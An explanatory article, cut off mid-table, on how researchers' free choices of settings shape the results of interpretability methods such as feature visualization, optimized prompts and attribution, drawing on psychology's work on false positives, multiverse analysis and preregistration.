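# Researcher degrees of freedom in optimization-based interpretability methods

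## What researcher degrees of freedom are

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in a study that a researcher could defensibly make in different ways and that can change the result. Examples include which observations to drop, which measure to report and when to stop collecting data. Often several options would pass peer review. The term comes from psychology, but the same problem arises in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned or why it acts as it does. To use three common interpretability methods (feature visualization, attribution and activation steering), researchers must choose many settings, often with no independent way to check which are right.

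### Flexible analysis in psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) and illustrated it with an absurd finding. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the other group, with p = .040. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no real effect exists, and psychologists conventionally call anything below .05 significant.

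A song cannot change a person's birth date, so the result was false, even though every statement in the write-up was true. The write-up left out that the full study had 34 participants, a third song and ten further measures. It also left out that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants and stopped without a rule fixed in advance. Without the adjustment for father's age, p rose to .33.

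The arithmetic behind such results is short. Suppose no effect exists and a researcher runs twenty independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, that is, of detecting an effect that is not there. One analysis correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. All twenty do so with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. So

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A reader who sees only the significant analysis will assume an error rate of 5%, but the procedure that produced it has an error rate of 64%.

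Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so they produce fewer false positives than the same number of independent tests would. In one of their simulations, Simmons and colleagues tested two moderately correlated outcomes and the average of the two, and got a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. But the rate rose to 60.7% when the simulated researcher could also add ten observations per group after a nonsignificant result, choose whether to control for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions.

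Researchers can do all of this in good faith. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right decision, combined with the wish for a significant result. In about 30 articles that used reaction times, they found that cut-offs for a "too fast" response ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. No cut-off was clearly wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them, including one that gave a significant result.

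Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researcher degrees of freedom can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one test. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about coding, exclusion and comparison. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ beforehand. A researcher who "fishes" tries many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most scientists instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), whose details depend on the data they got. With other data, they would have run a different test that seemed just as reasonable.

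A researcher who runs only one test can still raise the false-positive rate by choosing that test after looking at the data. Suppose a study has two independent groups of equal size, men and women, with no real effect in either. The researcher sees a larger gap among the men, thinks of a good reason why men should respond more strongly, and tests only them. The false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, because choosing the group with the larger gap is equivalent to testing both. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, rejects the defence "I only did one comparison" for this reason. He also sees little difference between choices in processing the data and choices in analysing them, since both create forking paths.

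*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) measured how much results depend on choices that analysts make in good faith. For each of 100 published studies, at least five independent analysts used the original data to test one claim by their best judgement. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes were much less stable, and only 34% of the reanalyses with a comparable estimate were close to the original. The analysts had seen the published studies, which may have made their choices more like the original ones, so true disagreement could be wider.

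### Neural networks and the three methods

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category. A language model takes in text, split into pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

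A gradient lists how fast a chosen output would change if each adjustable number, such as a pixel, a weight, or an activation, increased slightly. Software computes gradients quickly, so a researcher can raise or lower almost any quantity in a network by adjusting those numbers in many small steps.

Feature visualization means optimizing an input, usually an image, so that it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The program typically starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the activation a(x) with respect to the image x. Left alone, this tends to end in something that looks like static, so researchers add a regularizer R(x), a penalty or constraint that pushes the image towards a preferred form such as smoothness. With a penalty, the search is for

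x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researcher then looks at x* and says what the unit detects.

Attribution scores how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel or token. Another replaces a feature with a baseline, a reference value that represents the feature's absence, and measures how far the output falls. A third looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the output intact by optimizing a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that fade each feature towards its baseline. When the mask covers internal components instead of input features, the result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

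In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v, called the steering vector, to the activations h at some layer while the model runs. This gives h + αv, where α is the steering strength. The vector v is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, but some researchers train it with gradients instead. If the model's answers become more polite, researchers conclude that v is related to politeness inside the network.

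An interpretability method is optimization-based in the strict sense when a program maximizes a written objective over an image, a mask or a vector. Plain gradients and differences of averages don't involve this step, but a person using them still optimizes by trying a layer, a strength or a baseline, looking at the output, and trying another until it looks right. Strictly optimization-based methods usually involve this manual search too, since somebody has to pick λ. Unlike the program's objective, which anyone can read in the code, the person's objective is often not written down.

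### Tuning without ground truth

Tuning is a normal part of machine learning. Engineers tune a classifier against labelled images, so they can see when a bad setting produces wrong answers. Researchers seldom have correct answers to check an explanation against. Nobody has a list of what each unit in a large network detects, which is why they need the method. They can test settings on small networks built with a known mechanism, but a setting that works there may fail on a network trained in the ordinary way.

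Researchers are then left to choose settings by how the image looks. Suppose a researcher visualizes a unit and gets static, raises the smoothness penalty, sees fur and an eye, stops, and reports a dog detector. Each step is reasonable, and static would have told the reader nothing. But the dog may come partly from the unit, partly from a regularizer that favours natural-looking images, and partly from the researcher's decision to stop when a dog appeared. If a wheel had appeared two settings earlier, the researcher might have stopped there. Gelman and Loken write this kind of data-dependent analysis choice as φ(y), though here the result is a picture rather than a p-value.

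If a researcher chooses settings because they give the clearest picture, that clarity is poor evidence that the unit has a clear function, even though the settings may be the best available. Gelman and Loken relay a similar argument from work on political science. A researcher with several reasonable measures may argue that the one with a significant result is probably the least noisy. This may well be correct, but it is a mistake to then draw conclusions from that measure alone.

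Psychology has an advantage here because a significance test has a stated error rate when no effect exists, which made it possible to calculate the 64% figure. The equivalent rate for a convincing image or a sensible-looking heat map is unknown until somebody measures how often the method produces one from a network or unit with nothing to find.

### Three kinds of variation

A specification is a choice of one value for every setting. When two runs of a study give different results, it is important to know why.

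Some choices change what an analysis measures. An attribution with a black baseline image measures which pixels matter compared with darkness, while one with a blurred copy of the input as its baseline measures what the fine detail adds. The two sets of scores can therefore differ without either being wrong. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a parallel from psychology, where the share of correct responses in a task and a score that corrects for response bias are both standard measures of performance but capture different things. Researchers should report such results separately and state what each one measures.

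Arbitrary choices are those that nobody thinks should affect the answer, such as a slightly larger optimizer step size or a trivial rewording of a prompt template. If changing one of them reverses a conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, whatever its p-value.

Results also vary randomly when the same specification is run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) or a different sample of prompts. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the run, and reduce its effect by averaging over more runs or prompts. This averaging does not remove the effect of arbitrary choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) note in *Specification curve analysis* that analytical decisions add variability that standard errors do not reflect. In the data of Aczel and colleagues, large samples did not visibly reduce disagreement between analysts.

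Deciding whether a choice changes the research question or is arbitrary takes argument. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, there are principled reasons to treat the options as equivalent. In a Type N decision, there are principled reasons not to, because the options measure different things, estimate different effects, or differ in precision. In a Type U decision, it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent. An option that is only a worse measure of the same thing is neither arbitrary nor question-changing, and the researcher should drop it.

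Treating options as equivalent when they are not could hide a real effect among unsound results. Five two-way choices make 32 specifications, but if each choice had one right option, only one specification would be sound. Many interpretability settings look like Type U for now, because it is unclear whether their options are equivalent. For example, the layer at which to add a steering vector could be a matter of convenience, or it could determine which stage of the network's processing the experiment examines.

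### Multiverse analysis, specification curves and preregistration

Multiverse analysis means running the same study under every defensible specification and reporting all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for choices in data processing, to show how robust a finding is and which choices it depends on. The paper applied it to a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. In the first study, the original analysis gave p = .012. Five processing choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, could be combined in 180 ways, of which 120 were consistent. Seven of those 120 combinations, about 6%, gave a significant result.

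Researchers now apply the term to choices at every stage, from measurement to the statistical model. Two possible summaries of how conclusions vary with these choices are the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different conclusions, and the modal share, the share of specifications that support the most common conclusion. Neither is the probability that a conclusion is correct. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that the most frequent result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other. A result's frequency depends on which options researchers list, and listing three near-copies of one option counts it three times.

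A specification curve is a way to display and test a multiverse. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) have the researcher first list all specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and are not redundant. The researcher then plots the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath, and finally tests whether the whole set is compatible with no effect. They applied the method to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 supported the original finding at the usual significance threshold. For the joint test, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes to break any real link between names and deaths, re-ran all 1,728 specifications, and repeated this many times to see what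 curves chance alone produces. Shuffling accounts for the overlap between specifications, which the simple 0.95²⁰ calculation cannot do.

Preregistration means fixing hypotheses, settings and decision rules in a dated public record before seeing the results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) argue in *False-Positive Citations* that the plan matters more than the prediction. Researchers may register just a question and the exact way they will answer it, and they may still explore freely as long as readers can tell which analyses were planned in advance. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, argues that registering a prediction makes a theory falsifiable, while registering an analysis plan controls the false-positive rate.

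Simmons and colleagues ask for registration before any data exist, and concede that people who analyse existing datasets cannot do this. A trained neural network is similar to an existing dataset, since anyone with access can query it in seconds and many already have. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) instead asks for registration before researchers observe the outcomes. That rule is workable for a model that others have studied, but readers must trust that the researchers had not already looked at the outcomes.

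Preregistration also doesn't make the choice of specification less arbitrary. A researcher who registers one specification out of 36 can't choose another after seeing the results, but nobody learns what the other 35 would have given. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the entire specification curve instead, so that the researcher doesn't have to commit blindly to one valid analysis when another might support the opposite conclusion.

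## Free choices in feature visualization

Before a program can maximize a(x) − λR(x), a unit's activation minus a weighted penalty, the researcher must choose which activation to use, what image to start from, how to represent the image as numbers, what to penalize, how to disturb the image during optimization, and when to stop. Afterwards, the researcher chooses which images to show. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes an influential set of choices for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, and later researchers have changed almost all of them.

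### A two-number example

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers. The number x₁ is the strength of a coarse pattern, such as a broad patch of light, and x₂ is the strength of a high-frequency pattern, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. A unit's activation is x₁ + 3x₂, so it responds three times as strongly to the fine pattern. The researcher penalizes large values of both numbers, with a weight λ on the fine one, and maximizes

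x₁ + 3x₂ − ½(x₁² + λx₂²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 1 − x₁ = 0 and 3 − λx₂ = 0, so the best image is (1, 3/λ). With λ = 1 it is (1, 3), which is mostly fine detail, and with λ = 9 it is (1, 1/3), which is mostly the coarse pattern. Depending on the choice of λ, a researcher could therefore describe the same unit as responding mainly to fine detail or mainly to the coarse pattern.

A change of parameterization can have the same effect on the early steps without changing the objective. With λ still at 1, the program could adjust a number u instead of x₂, where x₂ = u/3. Starting from a blank image, the gradient for (x₁, x₂) is (1, 3), so a step of size 0.1 would give (0.1, 0.3). The gradient for (x₁, u) is (1, 1), so the same step size raises u by 0.1 and x₂ by a third of that, giving (0.1, 0.033), which has the same proportions as the λ = 9 image.

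The maximum is still (1, 3), but the search now approaches it nine times more slowly in the fine direction. After 10 steps the image is about (0.65, 0.32), and after 200 it is about (1.00, 2.68). When the researcher stops the search therefore determines whether the image shows mainly a coarse pattern or fine detail.

### What to maximize and where to start

GoogLeNet applies the same detector at every position in an image. A neuron is the detector at one position, and a channel is the detector at all positions. Maximizing a channel fills the whole image with repeats of a pattern, while maximizing a neuron mainly affects the part of the image that feeds into the neuron. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images, but a researcher can also maximize a whole layer or the score for a category such as "dog".

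A classifier's raw category scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two categories, dog and cat, the probability of "dog" depends only on the dog logit minus the cat logit. A search that maximizes this probability can therefore succeed by removing every trace of cat, without adding any dog. Olah and colleagues give this as the standard explanation for why maximizing logits produces better-looking images, but add that softmax may be harder to optimize through.

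Recent papers use other objectives. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) sums the activations of several neurons, so one neuron could account for most of the image. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions that stand for concepts, and divides the activation along the direction by the overall size of the layer's activation. An image that activates the layer weakly, but almost purely along that direction, can then score higher than one that activates the direction strongly but also activates many others. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, choices between these objectives are mostly Type N decisions, because the options measure different things.

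The starting image is usually random noise, but this failed in Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026). Their paper, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualized parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. It studied single channels and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

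To solve this, they steered the diffusion model towards the feature, let it generate an image, and started the optimization from that image. On all six channels and six features in this comparison, random starts ended in noise, while steered starts gave trees, feathers or flowers. But they had picked these twelve because steering already gave promising images. They also chose the steering strength by eye, looking for a recognizable object that would not determine the result. One house-like pattern turned out to come from the random seed, since it also appeared on unrelated channels. For one feature, at one stage of the denoising, the final images still resembled the steered start, so they were weak evidence of what the optimization had found.

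### Pixels, frequencies and phases

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a frequency (how fine it is), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). In the Fourier parameterization, the program adjusts these waves instead of pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. Natural images have most of their energy in coarse waves, so after this scaling, an equal change to every parameter alters the coarse pattern more than the fine detail. They also measured the correlations between colours in the training images and removed them from the parameterization.

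This technique, known as preconditioning, changes which direction is steepest but not where the maxima are. Olah and colleagues thought their images looked much better with it, and asked whether it merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. They found evidence for both and left the question open. Ordinary search kept improving the images as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and had not finished. But with every other regularizer switched off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

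The two-number example has only one maximum, so with enough steps preconditioning makes no difference. A real network has many local maxima, images that no small change can improve. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that each has a basin of attraction, the region from which a search reaches it, and that the parameterization affects the sizes of these basins. Its toy example has two variables, x and y, and minimizes (x² − 1)² and (y² − 1)². Each variable ends at 1 or −1, and from random starts their signs match half the time. If the variables share a common component, their signs match more often, although the objective is the same.

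Some parameterizations also limit which images can be produced. The 2018 article generates images with a small network that turns each position into a colour, which gives smooth, glowing shapes, with finer detail when the network has more layers. Another parameterization lets parts of the image become transparent and rewards transparency, so that only the areas that affect the unit's activation stay visible. Without transparency, a reader cannot tell which parts of a picture the unit responds to and which are filler.

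Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a stricter constraint, known as MACO. They had found that the Fourier method, applied to a newer type of classifier called a vision transformer, gave images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have. MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases. If r is the list of fixed magnitudes and φ the list of phases, the image is

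x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. This removes the penalty weight λ, so there is one setting fewer to tune.

But fixing the magnitudes is also a strong choice. In the two-number example, it would mean fixing the sizes of x₁ and x₂ at typical values, say 1 and 1/3, and optimizing only their signs. The result would be (1, 1/3) for this unit, and also for a unit that responded a hundred times more strongly to fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

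They also tested whether the images help people, using a task that Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2021. Participants saw visualizations of a unit and then chose which of two partly covered photographs would activate it more. Among 174 participants, those who saw MACO images did better than those who saw images made with the 2017 method. The performance of the 2017-method group did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no visualization. This is good evidence that the choice of method affects how useful the images are, though the test covered only units in the output layer.

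### Penalties and priors

Olah and colleagues place regularizers on a spectrum from weak to strong. At the weak end, researchers use no regularizer and usually get static. Penalizing high frequencies, for example with total variation (a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels), reduces noise but also suppresses real edges. Random transformations of the image are stronger, and learned priors, which keep the image close to what a separate generative model has learned about photographs, are stronger still. At the far end, the researcher stops optimizing and searches a dataset for real images that activate the unit.

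Both weak and strong regularization can mislead. Weak regularization shows what drives the unit, but with inputs that the network may never receive in use. Geirhos and colleagues later exploited this gap to build networks with arbitrary, misleading visualizations. Strong regularization produces realistic images, but they may include features that merely co-occur with what activates the unit. If a unit detects fur, for example, a learned prior may add the rest of the dog.

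Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the problem in terms of probability. The image that maximizes a(x) − λR(x) also maximizes

exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor works like a prior because it sets which images count as plausible before anyone looks at the unit. Under a total variation penalty, for example, smooth images count as more plausible. The picture reflects both factors, and a viewer cannot separate their effects by looking at it.

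Zhou and colleagues instead use a diffusion model as the prior. Four people and two AI models rated images for 100 randomly chosen features, with the method that made each image hidden. They scored how clearly each set of images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4, and the human average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. Another method, which controls a diffusion model through text prompts, averaged only 1.95 among the human raters, so using a diffusion model does not guarantee a high rating. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

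*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, typically 50, instead of maximizing activation. Small penalties on total variation and on the size of pixel values can remove remaining noise. The paper shows images made with different weights for these two penalties side by side. The images visibly change, but people did not rate them, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone would describe the neuron differently.

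This method also requires choices about which layers to match, how to weight them, and which reference images to use. Matching only early layers reproduces colours and textures, while matching later ones brings in shapes. The researchers weighted the last block 100 times as much as the others in one network and a tenth as much in another. With 20 images from outside the category added to the reference set, CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, correctly recognized 47% of the visualizations, down from 67%. The network under study still classified more than 99% of them correctly, so its classifications did not show that the pictures had become worse.

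In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images higher than those of the alternatives for how well they fitted a category name and how well they matched real images that activate a neuron. VITAL has an advantage in the matching task because it uses such images as its target. In a second study, 42 people did the prediction task on nine neurons inside the network and were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. Both studies compare whole methods at chosen settings, so they don't show how much the penalty weights contribute.

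Even image size can affect the results. When Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on the ResNet50 classifier, the network assigned 29% of the images to the intended category at 224 pixels per side, but 2% at 1,024 pixels. The researchers nevertheless found the larger images easier to read, so the best size would have depended on whether they judged the images by readability or by the network's response.

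### Random transformations

A picture that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels stops producing the intended activation when it is shifted slightly. To exclude such pictures, Olah and colleagues randomly transformed the image before every optimization step. They added 16 pixels of padding, shifted (jittered) the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees in either direction, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding.

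MACO uses two transformations, random crops and added noise. When Fel and colleagues removed them in a test on one vision transformer, the logit for the intended category rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real members of the category. Removing all transformations from the 2017 method raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4. Transformations make images more realistic but lower the activation, and a researcher cannot decide from the activation alone how much of it to give up.

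The amount of jitter can also affect a numerical finding. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied whether some channels in a classifier respond to the same pattern at two sizes because the classifier adds each block's input to the block's output. Longon visualized each channel at the block's input and again just before the addition. A channel counted as scale-invariant if enlarging the input visualization raised the activation just before the addition, and if the activations for the two visualizations were within a factor of 1.5 of each other after the addition. About 18% of channels met both conditions in each of two blocks, 23 channels in one and 46 in the other.

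Longon followed the 2017 recipe but changed the jitter with depth, because high jitter often failed to produce a strongly activating image. Two early blocks had no jitter, one block and part of another had up to 4 pixels, and the rest had the usual 16. The appendix discloses this, and the reason is sensible. But both conditions depend on how strongly particular images activate a channel, which jitter can affect. In the block that only partly used 4 pixels, the images from just before the addition were the ones that did, so the second condition compared images made with different settings. Longon obtained the counts of 23 and 46 with this one set of jitter values, and notes that results may also vary between runs.

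A separate experiment gives the finding some support. Relative to the damage on normal photographs, disabling the channels that passed hurt accuracy on enlarged photographs slightly more than disabling random channels did. This experiment uses visualizations to select the channels but not to measure the effect.

### Stopping, diversity and selection

Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of the Adam optimizer with a learning rate (step size) of 0.05. Adam divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the two-number example, a first Adam step of size 0.1 would go to (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.1, 0.3), so the choice of optimizer also affects the early balance between coarse and fine patterns. MACO used 256 steps, a learning rate of 1.0 and a variant of Adam.

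Szokalski and Modrzejewski stopped after 100 steps at a rate of 0.05, because runs of 1,000 or 2,000 steps added visible high-frequency artifacts. Stopping early therefore worked as a regularizer that does not appear in the written objective.

A single image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimized several images together and added a diversity term, which penalizes similarity between them. For one unit, a single image showed eyes and downward curves, suggesting that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a fur texture. Real images that activated the unit supported this interpretation, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. However, the diversity term can make unrelated objects appear, including eyes, and the researchers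 said they did not yet understand the benefits of different forms of the term.

The last choice is which images to print. Olah and colleagues reported that random directions in a layer often look interpretable. They illustrated this with examples they had picked by hand for interpretability, as they noted in the caption. Such examples show that interpretable random directions exist, but not how common they are.

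Szokalski and Modrzejewski could not decide whether to add noise to the image at each step, so they ran every later comparison both ways and reported the better result for each feature. If a meaningless feature gave a readable picture 20% of the time, the better of two independent runs would be readable 36% of the time. They also used five random seeds and up to three denoising stages, and the figures show a selection of the resulting images. The best defence of their results is that one feature consistently gave diagonal strokes across seeds and stages, which would rarely happen by chance.

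The researchers also tuned the other settings by eye, changing one at a time and keeping a new value only if the images looked better. For one feature, weak regularization gave a muddy texture that looked like a crowd. Stronger random transformations gave clear cables, as did a penalty that keeps the image's overall statistics in the normal range. Cables also appeared in the real images that activated the feature, so the researchers concluded that regularization had helped the search escape an uninterpretable local maximum. That is plausible, and the real images are a useful independent check, but a reader shown only one version would have named the feature "crowd" or "cables" depending on a setting.

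Five of their settings had four levels each and two more could be on or off, which makes 4⁵ × 2² = 4,096 specifications. Tuning one setting at a time covers a few dozen of them and can miss cases where the best value of one setting depends on another.

The field has not settled on a standard method for feature visualization. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features from sparse autoencoders using two penalties and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* uses the default transformations of a software library, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses MACO. Library defaults limit a researcher's freedom to tune, but they may not suit a new network.

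### Optimized prompts for language models

In a language model, the equivalent of an optimized image is a prompt that strongly activates a chosen feature. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program cannot gradually change one word into another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) avoided this problem by optimizing a continuous input, which can lie between words. Most later methods swap whole tokens. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to suggest replacements, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

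Prompts optimized to activate a feature are often gibberish, so researchers may add a fluency penalty. They maximize f(t) − λS(t), where f(t) is the feature's activation on prompt t, S(t) is high when the language model assigns low probability to the prompt's tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) keep a set of prompts, from fluent ones with lower activation to garbled ones with higher activation, so readers can see how the choice of λ affects the result. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for comparing such methods.

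In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured the effects of several of these choices on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 50 mostly difficult features, three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap in activation between the best and worst runs from the same start was 20% of the feature's highest activation on real text. A start written by a language model did better than a start of random tokens in 62% of cases. A researcher who runs the search once could therefore mistake a poor local maximum for the input that activates the feature most.

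They then varied the fluency weight λ from 0.3 to 9. Higher weights lowered activation across the whole feature set. Three raters, one of them an author, also scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). Adding a penalty with λ = 1 made no significant difference to the scores, but prompts with higher activation tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.645. The raters could see an explanation of each feature and real examples, so they were judging whether a known pattern was visible in the prompt, which is easier than working out the pattern from the prompt alone.

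## Free choices in attribution

Researchers choose many settings both before and after computing attribution scores, though the scores can seem more objective than optimized images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For example, many methods have to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most networks have no natural way to represent absence.

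Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both features equal to 1. The output is 1, and would be 0 if either feature were 0. The methods below give x₁ a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on their settings.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

A plain gradient map leaves few settings open, but it is often noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore average the gradients over noisy copies of the input:

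M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε),

where M is the gradient map, n is the number of copies, and ε is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ.

The number of copies affects only random error, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. The noise level, σ, matters more because it determines which function the map describes. As Sarpong and Commey explain, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whose output at each point is the average of the original network's outputs at noisy neighbours.

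Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad gave sharp maps that kept the structure of the image when the noise level was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They judged this by eye, because they had no ground truth, and the best level varied between images. A researcher could therefore adjust the noise level for each image until the map looks right. Noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples with these out-of-range pixels.

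Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead, and the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed network. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 1.

### Integrated gradients

Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the output is x up to a maximum of 1. Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so x gets no credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

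IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals α and averages 0.5 along the path. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 1, gives x₁ a score of 0.5, and x₂ gets the same score.

With the baseline (1, 0), the path consists of the points (1, α). Since x₁ does not change, its score is 0. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 1 along the whole path, so x₂ gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 1 in both cases.

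The choice of baseline is a Type N decision in Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, because changing the baseline changes what the attribution measures. With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution divides the credit between x₁ and x₂ when they appear together. With (1, 0), it measures what x₂ adds when x₁ is already present. But researchers do not always intend to change what they measure. Someone who picks a black image over a grey one may only want an image with no content, and in that case the difference between the two maps is a sign of fragility.

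The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is still 0, so x₂ again gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths can also meet this condition, but can give different scores. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1, while averaging over both orders of adding the features gives each a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

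*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. It gives four other sets of axioms and proves that, for each set, integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies it. Such results can justify the choice of path, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline.

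The last setting is the number of steps. A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at m points along the path. If the points are at α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, each feature in the example gets (m + 1)/(2m), which is 1 for one step, 0.55 for 10 and 0.525 for 20. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so a total of 1.1 shows that 10 steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Few settings in attribution have such a simple check. Completeness cannot be used to choose the baseline, because the scores add up correctly for every baseline.

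### Common baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains the assumptions about missingness behind several image baselines. The table summarizes the main options.

| Baseline | What absence means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or black | No light or signal | Black pixels get no credit, even if they form the object |
| Mean | The average input | The average may never occur, such as a uniform grey image |
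| Blurred copy | No fine detail | Favours edges and texture over smooth areas |
| Farthest valid image | Every pixel as different as possible | Still holds much information about the input |
| Random noise | No structure | Some pixels match the input by chance and get little credit |
| Training examples | A typical other input | Needs more samples, and depends on the dataset |

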